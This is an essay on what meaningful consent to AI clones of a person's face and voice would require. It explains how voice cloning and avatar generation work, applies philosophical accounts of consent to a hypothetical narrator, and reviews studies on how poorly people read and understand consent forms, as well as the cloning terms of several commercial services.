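# What meaningful consent to AI copies of a person's face and voice would require

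## What an AI copy of a face or voice is, and what permission does

A replica is an AI-generated copy of a real, identifiable person's face, body or voice that can do or say things the person never did or said. A voice clone is a replica of a voice that can speak any text someone types. Companies use replicas to narrate audiobooks, dub films and animate characters. Fraudsters and harassers use the same tools. Whether a replica serves or harms the person it copies depends heavily on whether that person agreed to it. Much of that agreement is now click-through consent, which means ticking a box or pressing a button next to terms that nobody has to open.

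### Making a replica

To clone a voice, engineers first train a general speech model on huge quantities of other people's speech, until it can turn written sentences into natural-sounding audio. The Qwen Team at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, used more than five million hours of speech in ten languages to train the system described in its *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026). Because the model has already learned grammar, breathing and the rise at the end of a question from other speakers, the sample from the person being copied can be short. It has to supply only what sets her voice apart.

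Qwen3-TTS can copy a voice from three seconds of audio. One method converts the recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice but not the words, and the model generates speech to match it. The other gives the model the recording and its transcript, and the model continues in the same manner, which better preserves the speaker's rhythm and intonation. A provider can also adjust the model itself on one person's recordings, which is called fine-tuning. When someone types a sentence, the model predicts the sound piece by piece and a decoder turns the pieces into an audio wave. The fastest version starts producing speech 97 milliseconds after the text arrives, which is quick enough for a live conversation.

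Many other systems do much the same. In *VoxMel TTS Technical Report*, Guan, Ye and colleagues (2026) compare their own voice-cloning system with nineteen others on two scores. The first is the percentage of words that speech-recognition software gets wrong when it transcribes the clone, and their best version scored 1.15 percent on an English test. The second compares a numerical fingerprint of the clone with one of the real voice, where 1 is a perfect match, and the same version scored 0.753. Small models can score nearly as well on similarity as much larger ones. ZipVoice, with about 0.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 0.697, against 0.714 for a version of Qwen3-TTS seventeen times as large.

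Those are machine scores, and a person's own followers are harder to fool. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026) played cloned voices of two social media creators, with permission, to 65 people who knew them. Listeners often recognised the voice but also pointed out where it differed from the original. The study used an older cloning system than the ones above, so it probably overstates slightly how well people can spot a clone. Strangers do worse. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which listeners struggle to tell real speech from synthetic speech at all.

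For a face, the sample can be a single photograph. The software in *MegaAvatar* (2026) crops out the face and runs it through a face-recognition network, which returns an identity embedding, the visual counterpart of the speaker embedding. This embedding keeps the face from drifting into somebody else's as the video goes on. An audio track drives the mouth and expression. A simplified three-dimensional model of the body sets posture and head movement, and if the user supplies no movements, another model generates them from the photograph and the audio. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes one system that adds hand gestures, also from one image, and others that replace the audio with a sequence of movements for the person in the picture to perform.

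Voice cloning is also merging with video generation. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026), a general video generator needed only one extra layer and fairly brief further training to produce speech in a voice taken from a short recording. *AudioLift* (2026) presents a method for making a talking three-dimensional head from one portrait and an audio file. Its ethics statement lists unauthorised impersonation and fabricated speech among the possible results and urges users to get permission.

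### Why a replica differs from a recording

An editor can cut or reorder a recording, or play it in a misleading context, but has only the sentences the speaker uttered. The speaker also had a say over each sentence, because she saw the line and could have stopped reading, though this is so ordinary that it hardly looks like consent. A voice clone removes that control, because the numbers that describe her voice don't limit what it can be made to say.

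In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) describe an actor who records speech for a text-to-speech system and permits its use for audiobooks. The same trained model could make the actor's voice deliver hate speech, endorse a politician or give financial advice. They conclude that informed consent to such a system is impossible. The example alone doesn't support so strong a claim, because a permission can have limits even when a technology has none. But it does show that "you may use my voice" permits far more with a clone than with a tape recording.

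### The people involved

An AI copy of a face or voice involves four parties: the person copied; the provider, which is the company that makes or hosts the replica; the user, who is anyone other than the person copied who makes content with it, licensed or not; and the audience that sees or hears the result. Sharma and colleagues mention a high school athletic director who cloned a principal's voice to fabricate racist remarks. The principal was the person copied, the athletic director was the user, and the people who heard the remarks were the audience. Anyone can be copied this way, and the 1,067 incident reports the same researchers gathered in the United States came from members of the general public as well as voice actors, internet personalities and people in politics.

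Sometimes no provider is there to ask whose voice is being copied. The Qwen Team, for example, released its models under an open licence, so a user can download one and run it without going through a company.

Ana, an invented professional audiobook narrator, is the example for most of what follows. A company that rents out synthetic voices offers her $1,200 for a one-year licence to clone her voice. Its customers will type text and her clone will read it. The offer arrives by email with a link, some terms and a box to tick. Ana would be the person copied, the company the provider, and its customers the users.

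### What consent changes

Before Ana agrees, the company has a duty not to clone her. *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty 2020) defines valid consent, in the sense used here, as consent that "successfully releases someone from a duty". It makes an act permissible that would otherwise wrong the person who consents. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called this effect magical because one person's decision alone changes what another may do. Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, quotes her best-known list of examples, in which consent turns a trespass into a dinner party and the commercial taking of someone's name and likeness into a biography.

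Such a duty seems to exist even though nobody touches Ana or takes anything from her. The clearest argument for it concerns the worst case, pornography. Benn (2025) argues in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* that pornography made from a person's likeness is, in a relevant sense, an image of that person, who therefore has a claim against its production. Extending this argument to a clone that reads gardening books requires a further step. Still, that clone would address strangers as Ana and compete with her for work, so it seems she should have a say.

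The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as given by one person to another's doing something to her, under a certain description. Ana's permission for the provider is therefore not automatically permission for its customers. The description matters because she does the same work whether she reads two hundred sentences for an audiobook or for a cloning model. If the company described only the audiobook, she consented to the reading but not to the clone.

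Even valid consent settles only what the company owes Ana. Hurd (2024), in *The Normative Force of Consent*, notes that consent may not be enough to make an act moral. For example, Ana can permit a clone that then deceives an audience who never agreed to be deceived. According to Tech Policy Press' *Digital twins demand a new social contract*, the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm treat consent as only one requirement for an acceptable digital duplicate of a person, alongside transparency, some positive value, steps to reduce harm, and respect for the context.

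### When consent is valid

*Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) gives the usual five elements of consent, which come from medicine and apply fairly easily to Ana's case.

1. Capacity. She is able to understand the choice and make it. If she ticks the box while still groggy from an anaesthetic, she isn't.
2. Disclosure. The company tells her what a reasonable person would need to know in order to decide. It fails if it leaves out that customers can type any text they like.
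3. Understanding. The information has to arrive as well as leave. Suppose the terms explain cloning accurately and Ana still believes that the company will replay her old recordings.
4. Voluntariness. Nobody forces or improperly pressures her. A publisher that threatens to tear up her existing contracts unless she agrees has spoiled her yes.
5. Decision. She actually authorises the clone, and knows that she is doing so. If she uploads a test reading for an audition and the company treats the upload as agreement, she has decided nothing.

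Dougherty offers a single explanation for several of these. Someone who asks for consent has duties to put the other person in a good enough position to choose, by disclosing what she needs to know and by not coercing her or clouding her judgement. If she says yes because the asker breached those duties, the asker cannot use her consent as a defence. In one of his cases, a patient who is unwilling to become sterile signs the form for an operation because the physician failed to mention that it will cause sterility. The physician therefore cannot use the signature as a defence.

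Philosophers disagree about the third condition. Some require a grasp of the act's purpose, risks and alternatives, because otherwise the person has not really governed her own affairs. Others think a rudimentary grasp of the act is enough, provided the asker took reasonable steps to explain the rest. They worry that patients misunderstand forms so often that the stricter rule might condemn much ordinary medicine. The two views differ less over cloning, because even a rudimentary description of the act has to include the fact that the product will say new things. A person who thinks she is agreeing to a recording therefore meets neither standard.

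### Signatures, contracts and licences

A signature is evidence of consent, not the consent itself. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees drug trials, explains in its guidance for researchers, *Informed Consent* (2023), that the form documents a process that also includes explanation, time for questions, a voluntary decision, and new information as the study goes on. The confusion is old. Beauchamp and Faden report a 1982 survey in which only 26 percent of US physicians mentioned the patient's permission or agreement when asked what informed consent meant.

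They trace part of the trouble to two meanings of "informed consent". It can mean that a person autonomously authorised something, or that an approval satisfied an institution's rules. Either can happen without the other. A thoughtful sixteen-year-old may autonomously authorise a treatment, but the hospital's rules may not count it as consent. Ana may tick the box without reading the terms, and the company will record a valid approval even though she authorised nothing in particular. Click-through consent is designed to satisfy an institution's rules. It is evidence of autonomous authorisation only if something else shows that the person knew what the click did.

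A contract is an exchange of promises, and promising differs from consenting. Hurd (1996) observes in *The Moral Magic of Consent* that people who promise create obligations for themselves, while people who consent create rights for others. In Ana's deal, she would promise to spend an afternoon recording, the company would promise to pay her $1,200, and she would separately permit the cloning. A contract and consent can each exist without the other. She could let her nephew clone her voice for a school project without a contract, and a court might hold her to a contract whose terms she never read and never, in the moral sense, agreed to. The distinction will matter if she changes her mind, because breaking a promise and withdrawing permission have different consequences.

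A licence is a legal permission. The holder of a right lets a named party do something she could otherwise stop, usually for stated uses, in stated places and for a stated period. For Ana, the right might be the right of publicity, which exists mainly in US states and lets people control commercial use of their name, image, voice or likeness. A publisher that owns the copyright in Ana's old audiobooks can license those recordings to a technology company. That licence may be valid for the recordings, but it would not show that Ana agreed to a clone of her voice.

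Whether Ana's tick in the box permits the clone therefore depends on several questions. Did she understand the terms, and if the company explained cloning properly, did it test whether the explanation worked? Did Ana tick the box herself, or did somebody with a recording of her do it? Could she have refused without losing work she depends on? Which uses did she permit, and does the permission really stop after a year? The company is also responsible for what other people can do with the clone, and for what happens to the copies and the finished audio if she withdraws. Customers will also find uses for her voice that nobody has thought of yet, and it is an open question whether she, or anybody, can agree to those.

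## How much people understand of the consent forms they sign

If Ana ticks the box, the company can prove that she agreed, but it is harder to prove that she understood. Most of the evidence on how often people understand what they sign comes from medicine, where researchers have quizzed clinical trial participants about their consent forms since at least 1980. These participants are in roughly Ana's position, because an organisation asks them to sign a document proposing something unfamiliar. But they usually get more help, because a member of staff talks them through the form and answers questions, while Ana has an email and a link.

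### What trial participants know

Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 103 studies in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*. The studies tested 135 groups of 8 to 1,789 participants each, in trials of cancer drugs, vaccines and many other treatments. The researchers left out simulations with healthy volunteers and experiments with improved forms, so their figures describe the consent that patients and parents ordinarily gave.

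| What participants had to know | Share who knew it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3% |
| The study's purpose | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
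| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7% |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4% |
| The trial was comparing treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5% |
| Success was uncertain | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2% |
| The name of at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| What a placebo (dummy treatment) is | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomization (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

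About a quarter of participants didn't know they were in a research study. Participants understood randomization and placebos least, probably because ordinary medical care doesn't prepare people for them. Patients expect the doctor to pick the treatment. Voice cloning may be hard to understand for the same reason. A narrator expects a microphone to record what she says, and years of audiobook work wouldn't prepare her for a product that uses her voice to generate sentences she never said.

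How well people appear to understand a consent form depends on how researchers ask. Two thirds of participants understood the risks, but only 54.9 percent could name one. People also did worse on several points when they answered in their own words than when they chose from a list. Tam and colleagues suspect that lists overstate understanding, because people can pick a right answer without thinking it through.

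Most of these tests are also memory tests. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 questionnaire studies, and in all but one the participants had to answer without looking at the form. Some researchers tested people within the hour and others waited years. In the larger analysis, the longer the wait, the fewer people could name a risk or knew about confidentiality. Someone who fails a test five years later may have understood the form when she signed it, which is when understanding matters for valid consent. The pooled figures include both late tests, which understate people's original understanding, and multiple-choice tests, which overstate it.

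Results also varied widely among the 14 studies. The share who understood randomization ranged from 10 percent, in a group of Argentine patients, to 96 percent, in a group of Americans considering an HIV vaccine trial. In four of the studies, at least two thirds of participants understood randomization, so Pietrzykowski and Smilowska overstate the problem when they conclude that only a small minority of patients grasped randomization, placebos and risks.

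When results vary this widely, some statisticians prefer to describe each study separately. Tam and colleagues averaged the results anyway, partly to find out what drives the differences. Participants with less education were less likely to know that they were in research, that they could withdraw, or what randomization and placebos were. Critically ill patients did worse on several points, and people in low-income countries were less likely to know that they could refuse or leave. Ana is healthy and reads for a living, so she would probably understand more than the average participant, but many of the people that companies want to copy won't have her advantages.

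None of the thirteen items improved over the thirty years the studies cover, or when the researchers looked only at the two decades after the World Health Organization published guidelines on running trials properly. They suggest that understanding may have reached its maximum, that trials may have become more complicated, that nobody may have tried hard enough to explain them, or that the analysis may have been too weak to detect a gain. The last explanation deserves some weight because several confidence intervals are more than twenty points wide and could hide a modest improvement. An updated meta-analysis by Chengai Wu and colleagues appeared in 2024, but it can't settle the matter because PLOS ONE retracted it the following year (*Retraction*, 2025).

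Newer studies show similarly uneven understanding. Swedish researchers questioned 80 patients who had been invited to join a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer (*Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, 2025). More than 80 percent got six of the questions right, including one about whether they could decline. Fewer than half got five others right, including those on the trial's risks, the unproven nature of the treatment and the insurance arrangements. People seem to understand their right to refuse better than they understand what they would be agreeing to.

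The Swedish team used the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, the most popular tool for measuring how well participants understand what they have agreed to. *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (Faisal, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 148 studies to see how well such questionnaires had been tested for whether they give consistent results and measure what they are supposed to. Only three had strong evidence behind them, and the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire was not one of the three.

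### How many people understand all of it

Each figure in the table covers only one item, but a person who knows she can withdraw and doesn't know the risks hasn't understood what she is agreeing to. Four of the items seem essential to almost any consent: what is being agreed to, its purpose, its risks, and whether she can withdraw. Ana would need to know that the company will build a clone rather than just store a recording, that it will rent the clone to customers, that those customers could make it say things she would hate, and whether she can end the arrangement.

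The studies don't report how many participants knew all four, but the separate figures allow a rough estimate. If knowing one item made a person no more or less likely to know another, the shares would simply multiply:

0.747 × 0.696 × 0.670 × 0.758 ≈ 0.26

About 26 percent would understand all four if understanding one made a person no more likely to understand the others. That assumption is almost certainly wrong, because how carefully a person reads affects their understanding of all four, so the real share should be higher.

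The share of people who understood all four items can't be higher than 67 percent, the share who understood the risks. It would be that high only if everyone who understood the risks also understood the other three items. There is no useful minimum, because the shares who missed each item (25.3, 30.4, 33.0 and 24.2 percent) add up to more than 100. In principle, everybody could have missed something, although only if people's gaps were spread out in a very odd way. The share who understood all four is likely between 26 and 67 percent, but even that range is approximate because the four averages come from partly different sets of studies.

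Tam and colleagues cite an earlier review, covering research up to 2006, in which around 50 percent of participants understood all the components. That figure is within the range, but they also compare it with their own figures for single items, so it may not be the share of people who understood everything.

If a voice company signed up 1,000 narrators who understood its terms as well as trial participants understand theirs, between 330 and 740 of them would fail to understand at least one of the four essentials. Philosophers who hold the stricter view of understanding would call those consents defective. Others require only a rudimentary grasp of the act, and the nearest figure for that is the 74.7 percent of participants who knew they were in research. About 250 of the narrators would therefore fail to meet even the lenient standard.

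### Feeling informed

A company can't reliably find out whether people understand a consent form by asking them. Many click-through forms already include the line "I have read and understood the terms", and most people who tick it are probably sincere, but they are often wrong.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review includes a study by Bertoli and colleagues of 105 patients in rheumatology trials in Argentina. More than 80 percent recalled reading the whole form, and 51.4 percent rated their knowledge of the study as high. When the researchers tested them, 14.3 percent had a high level of knowledge and 27.6 percent had a low one. Only a tenth of the patients understood randomization.

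The gap also appears when people are encouraged to read the form. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, asked 334 American adults to imagine deciding as patients whether to join a stroke prevention trial. They gave 103 of them the 21-page form that a drug company had used for a real trial in thirty countries. Participants knew they would be asked about it, and a timer on each page encouraged them to read. On average, this group answered 65.7 percent of the questions correctly, and fewer than a third could identify the drug's most common risk. Yet 93.2 percent felt well informed or very well informed.

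Another group read a 14-page version in plainer language and scored 79.3 percent, nearly fourteen points higher than the first group. The share who felt well informed was 96.2 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the first group's, presumably because it had almost no room to rise. The participants were healthy people with nothing at stake, so real patients might read more carefully, or might be too worried to. Either way, asking people whether they feel well informed is a poor way to find those who didn't understand, because more than nine in ten say yes.

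This makes it hard to conclude much from other studies in which people rate their own understanding. In *Digital Informed Consent/Assent in Clinical Trials Among Pregnant Women, Minors, and Adults* (2025), a study of digital consent materials in several countries, the average self-rating was above 85 out of 100 in all three groups. The materials may have been excellent, but people also seem to rate their understanding highly when the materials are bad.

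A more encouraging study, *Understanding Informed Consent* (Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues, 2026), showed 275 Romanian adults a description of a minor diagnostic procedure and then asked them eight multiple-choice questions. The average score was 6.81. People who felt they had understood tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

Several features of the study pushed the scores up. The researchers recruited through Facebook, WhatsApp and their own email contacts, and about seven in ten participants had a university degree. They also excluded the answers of 22 people who failed an attention check. That makes sense for testing whether a text is clear, but some people who sign a company's consent forms will read them carelessly. The study does show that attentive, educated people can follow a short explanation of a simple procedure. That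 is good news for Ana, because the basic facts about cloning fit in a few sentences.

### Knowing the facts and missing what follows from them

Some people can repeat what a form told them without understanding what it means for them. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, Chan, Silberman and colleagues (2025) tested 175 young patients and caregivers at a Toronto children's hospital on a research registry, a store of patients' medical data. Half first learned about the registry from a video and half from a written form. Both groups answered about 90 percent of the factual questions correctly.

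The last question asked participants whether they were eligible to join. Most were not, and both the form and the video had explained the criteria. Only about 35 percent answered correctly, again with no difference between the groups, although guessing on a true-or-false question would give about 50 percent. Those who got it wrong most likely assumed that a hospital wouldn't explain a registry to people who couldn't join it, and relied on that assumption instead of the criteria they had just read or heard. A single question is weak evidence, but the gap is very large.

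Two studies in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review found gaps in what participants understood. Schumacher and colleagues found that all of their 50 American cancer patients knew they were in a research study, but patients did not realise that the treatment was experimental rather than standard, and only 20 percent understood that its benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried extra risks. Krosin and colleagues asked 163 people in a malaria vaccine trial in Mali about withdrawing, and only 44 percent understood the consequences. In the large meta-analysis, the right to withdraw was the best-understood item, at 75.8 percent. The two figures come from different populations, so the difference between them proves little. Still, people can know that they may withdraw without knowing what happens afterwards. With a voice clone, the consequences are harder to know than the right itself,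 since other people may already have the finished audio.

The Mali study also shows that an average can be misleading. Among participants who lived in towns, 85 percent understood that taking part was voluntary, compared with 21 percent of rural participants.

Ana could make the same mistake as the Toronto families. She might correctly answer that customers can type any text they like without ever picturing her own voice recommending a diet pill to people who have listened to her read novels for ten years. She would pass a test that covered only the facts in the company's terms.

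### Whether people read the form at all

All but one of the 14 questionnaire studies took the form away before testing people on it. The exception, by Ponzio and colleagues, let 60 neurology patients in Italy consult the form while they answered. All of them knew about the right to withdraw. On the benefits of the study, the share of correct answers ranged from about 35 percent to 96.6 percent, depending on whether patients found the right passage. Even people who have the text in front of them and a reason to search it may not find what they need, and online, most people don't look.

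Researchers running a genetic study at the University of Michigan recorded how long 1,209 volunteers took to agree to a 2,833-word online form. Reading the whole form would take about 566 seconds, even at 300 words a minute. The median time was 53 seconds, enough to read less than a tenth of it. Almost a quarter of the volunteers agreed within ten seconds. About thirty volunteers (2.5 percent) found a link the researchers had hidden near the end of the text. Some volunteers may have opened the form more than once, which would make the recorded times too short, but it wouldn't explain why so few found the link.

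Those volunteers were young, healthy and taking part in something close to harmless, so they had little reason to read. But other groups behave in much the same way:

- *Participants Do Not Read Consent Forms in Online Studies* is an analysis of seven studies with 7,378 people from three different online panels. Between 6 and 8.9 percent spent long enough on the form to have read it, and 17.8 percent could have skimmed it. Older people were more likely to read.
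- In 2024 Parfenova, Niftulaeva and Carr reported that 1,283 participants in communication studies spent an average of 35.4 seconds on their consent forms.
- Fitzgerald (2026), in *Disconsent forms*, an undergraduate thesis, told 114 people at an Irish college that the study was about how they played the word game Wordle, and used an eye tracker to see how they read the information sheet. They gave it 47 seconds. People who said that they worried about their privacy looked no longer than anyone else.

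Parfenova and colleagues also found that neither the length of a form nor the difficulty of its language affected how long people spent on it. This seems to conflict with the American experiment, in which a shorter, plainer form raised scores by nearly fourteen points, probably because the two studies measured different stages. Emanuel and colleagues used timers and the prospect of a quiz to get people to read, and then the better form helped them. Left alone, most people decide to skip a form before they have seen whether it's any good, so better writing would do little for them.

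### NameDrop

*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2016) describes the best-known experiment on this subject, in which 543 American undergraduates were invited to sign up for NameDrop, a made-up competitor to LinkedIn. The students could read its privacy policy or skip it and agree with one click, and 74 percent skipped it. Everyone then had to open the terms of service, which should have taken at least fifteen minutes to read. They spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93 percent agreed. One clause in the terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and another allowed NameDrop to share their data with the National Security Agency. According to the paper, 98 percent of the students missed these clauses.

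The second experiment, in Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, had 500 American participants aged 50 and over, an age group that generally reports more concern about privacy than younger people. The terms required users to give up a kidney within six months of signing up, or another body part if they could not give a kidney. Again, most people (77.6 percent) skipped the privacy policy. All 500 had to open the terms, but the median time on the page was 32 seconds, and 83.4 percent accepted. When the researchers asked for concerns about the policies, 4 of the 500 mentioned the organ clause.

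These results are probably somewhat inflated. The researchers assume that anyone who didn't mention the clause hadn't noticed it, but someone could have noticed it, taken it for a joke and not commented. The participants were also answering a survey, and the older group went on to the next page whether or not they accepted the terms, so refusing made no difference. Fewer than 417 people would probably have let the kidney clause pass if they had thought someone might enforce it.

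None of this affects the reading times, however, and they fit what people do on real websites. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a study that tracked more than 48,000 visitors to software companies' sites. Fewer than 0.2 percent opened the terms of service, and those who did stayed about half a minute.

The researchers also compared what the older participants did with what they said they did. Just under half said they often or sometimes used one-click agreement, although more than three quarters had just done so. The participants estimated that they had spent over 16 minutes on Facebook's privacy policy when they joined, but those who opened NameDrop's policy spent a median of 24 seconds on it.

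Ana has more reason to read the consent form than anyone in these studies, because the offer is worth $1,200 and affects her living. Someone who uploads a selfie to an app that makes photographs talk is much more like the people who joined NameDrop. Ana and the app user might tick the same box, and the provider would then have the same record of agreement from each.

Asking people afterwards which clauses they remember won't show who read the form. A 2015 experiment, *Impact of Open Data Policies on Consent to Participate*, gave some participants a consent form with a paragraph on sharing the study's data and others the same form without it. Of those who had seen the paragraph, 36.7 percent said they remembered it, as did 34 percent of those who hadn't. In a small repeat of the study, participants spent an average of 26 seconds on the form, which had about 500 words.

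A provider could record the same thing, because it controls the page and can log when Ana opened the terms and when she ticked the box. If ten seconds passed, the log is good evidence that she didn't read them, and the provider has that evidence when it accepts her agreement. A gap of twenty minutes wouldn't show whether she read them, because she may have left the page open while doing something else.

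## Explaining cloning and testing whether the person understood

Besides logging how long Ana spent on its terms, a provider could write something she is more likely to understand, or check what she understood before it accepts her agreement. ElevenLabs, HeyGen and YouTube, which people use to copy their own voices and faces, give an idea of how far providers have got with this.

### What three services ask people to accept

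ElevenLabs sells synthetic voices, and anyone with a minute or two of clear audio can use its service to clone a voice. According to its customer guide, *Instant Voice Cloning*, the customer uploads or records the audio, names the clone, confirms that she has "the right and consent to clone the voice", and clicks a button to save it.

The agreement behind that click, ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)*, runs to about 9,500 words in its October 2026 version, which covers customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. That is a third longer than the 21-page drug-trial form that Emanuel and colleagues tested. At 238 words a minute, the adult reading speed they used, the terms would take about 40 minutes to read. A customer who wants to earn money by letting strangers use her clone must also accept the *Voice Library Addendum*, which adds about 1,900 words and eight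 minutes. The *Terms of Service* also treat browsing the website as agreement, even without a click.

Under these terms Ana would keep the rights to her recordings, but she would license ElevenLabs to use them and her voice to run and improve its services and to develop new products. The licence is perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide and free of charge, and the company can pass it on to others. To its credit, ElevenLabs explains each of these words. For example, it explains "irrevocable" as "this license cannot be withdrawn". It also promises not to commercialize her voice as a standalone product without her permission. She can delete the clone. She can also stop the company from training its models on her audio, but this doesn't affect training it has already done. If something goes wrong, the most she can claim is $100 or what she paid over the past year, whichever is more.

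ElevenLabs' sales page *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes* says that "Only you control access to your voice clone." That may well be true with respect to other customers, who can't use a clone unless its owner shares it. But the sentence doesn't mention that the company holds a permanent licence over the voice, and far more people probably read the sales page than the terms.

According to *Recording your Consent Video* from HeyGen, which makes video avatars, the person being copied must film herself reading a supplied text in under 30 seconds, even if someone else is ordering the avatar. Pictory, a video company that passes such footage to HeyGen, gives a version of the text in its help page *What is the consent footage needed to create an avatar clone*. In it, the speaker allows HeyGen to use the footage "to build a HeyGen Avatar for use on the HeyGen platform". This version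 doesn't cover who will write the avatar's lines, what they may not write, or how she can end the arrangement.

HeyGen's 23-word statement takes about ten seconds to read aloud, so the company could add to it. The sentence "Whoever holds the account can make this avatar say things I have never said" would take about six more seconds.

HeyGen puts the details in other documents, including its *Biometric Information Privacy Notice* (2024), which the company updated in May 2026 and which takes about 12 minutes to read. In the United States, HeyGen asks separately for permission to train its models on people's footage, and they can refuse and still get an avatar. HeyGen's *Content Moderation Policy* (2024) bars fraud, sexual content and political campaigning, among other things. Few people would expect its rule that customers may make religious videos, or educational videos that include nudity,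 only with custom avatars, which HeyGen builds from a particular person's footage. HeyGen leaves it to the customer to make sure that this person agrees to each use. An employee who films herself for her company's training videos would have to read the policy closely to learn that it allows her avatar in videos where stock avatars are barred.

YouTube has the simplest arrangement. An adult who owns a channel records a live selfie and her voice, sees a preview of her avatar, and either accepts it or records again. Only she can make original videos with the avatar, but other people can remix the short videos she publishes unless she turns remixing off. Deleting the avatar does not remove those videos or the remixes.

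Nowhere in the steps these companies describe does the person have to answer a question about what the copy can do.

### From trial forms to clones

The findings from clinical trials apply to cloning only in part. A clone may surprise a narrator as much as randomization surprises patients, but cloning is easier to explain. ElevenLabs' explanatory page *Voice cloning* states the main point in one clause: "cloned voices can say things the original speaker never said". Nearly every adult who reads that sentence can understand it.

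The later uses are harder to picture. A trial's consent form can list earlier patients' side effects and how often they occurred, but nobody can tell Ana how often customers will type something vile for her clone to say, because that depends on who subscribes and what they want. Narrators would probably be better than trial participants at describing the product but worse at describing how it might affect them.

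Trial participants also have protection that doesn't depend on their own understanding. Before anyone enrols, an ethics committee reads the consent form, weighs the risks and can demand changes. ElevenLabs needs no such approval for its terms. It can change them with immediate effect by giving notice, which may be only a new date at the top of the page, and it treats continued use as acceptance. When Ana agrees to be cloned, usually no one has reviewed the terms on her behalf for risks she doesn't understand.

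### How much a person has to understand

Some philosophers would say that a test of Ana's understanding asks too much. Gopal Sreenivasan has argued that researchers should aim for comprehension, but that enrolling a person who falls short of it isn't necessarily wrong. Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum argue that the asker must disclose much more than the other person must understand. On their view, Ana needs to understand that someone is asking for her permission, what the permission is for, and how to give or refuse it.

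In *Why 'understanding' of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research*, a paper on trials in emergency care for mothers and newborn babies, Kaye (2020) argues that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid consent, and that researchers have to weigh it against other values.

There are good reasons for this position. The person asking for consent controls what she discloses but not whether the other person understands it, so it seems unfair to blame her when a clear explanation fails. Adults often agree to surgery, mortgages and car repairs that they half understand, and most would be insulted if someone cancelled their decision for that reason. A patient who might benefit from a clinical trial gains nothing if the researchers turn her away because she can't explain what a placebo is.

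These reasons count for less when the product is a voice clone. Waiting a few days for Ana's answer harms nobody, and if she fails a quiz, she can read the explanation and try again. She may reasonably leave the details of an operation to her surgeon, who has a professional duty to act in her interest, but a voice company has no such duty, and its other customers pay it to have her voice read what they type.

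An ordinary click-through form is inadequate even on the disclosure view. Dougherty's account requires the asker to put the other person in a good enough position to choose. A company that logged Ana spending ten seconds on 9,500 words can hardly claim to have done that. If the duty is to make a reasonable effort to inform her, the company has to take some notice of whether the effort worked.

Despite its title, Kaye's paper also requires people to understand that a trial exists because doctors are uncertain about something, that it involves experimenting, and that they may not benefit. They need only the basics of randomization, and Kaye thinks that failing to understand it doesn't necessarily invalidate consent. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many things people need to understand.

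### What Ana should be able to say back

Five facts about a clone seem to matter most, and a company can turn each into a question. The right answers depend on the deal. The table gives the answers for someone who shares a clone of her own voice through ElevenLabs' library.

| Question | Right answer in ElevenLabs' library |
|---|---|
| What can the clone say? | Whatever a user types, unless a filter stops it |
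| Who can use it? | Paying and non-paying users of the library, while ElevenLabs has its own licence |
| What may users not do with it? | Anything the company's Prohibited Use Policy bars, though the filter may miss some of it |
| What will withdrawal not undo? | Users keep the audio they have made, and those who already added the clone can use it until a notice period ends |
| What does she earn? | An amount that depends on use, with nothing from non-paying users |

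Some of these answers would surprise people. Ana would have to turn the filter on, and if she did so after sharing her voice, it would apply only to users who added the clone from then on. She would choose the notice period, and a longer one may earn her more, but she could never shorten it later. When companies use her clone for automated conversations, ElevenLabs pays at most one cent a minute. To earn the $1,200 in Ana's offer that way, the clone would have to talk for at least 2,000 hours.

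The person copied may not be the customer. Synthesia's *User Terms of Service* describes custom avatars as made for the customer and at the customer's direction, so an employee whose firm orders one should be able to explain that the firm decides what the avatar does.

On the lenient view of understanding, the company must ask the first two questions, because they cover what it will do with her voice, but it only has to disclose the information covered by the other three. The stricter view requires all five questions. Asking the extra three takes about a minute, so the company can ask all five without deciding which view is right.

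### Shorter and clearer text

The obvious way to teach people these facts is to write less. In *Seeking Ways to Inform the Uninformed*, Perrault and Keating (2017) randomly gave 547 people one of seven versions of an online consent form that varied in line spacing, bullet points, bold type and diagrams. The layout made no significant difference to how much people read or understood. When asked what would get them to read the forms, participants most often suggested making them shorter and highlighting the important parts.

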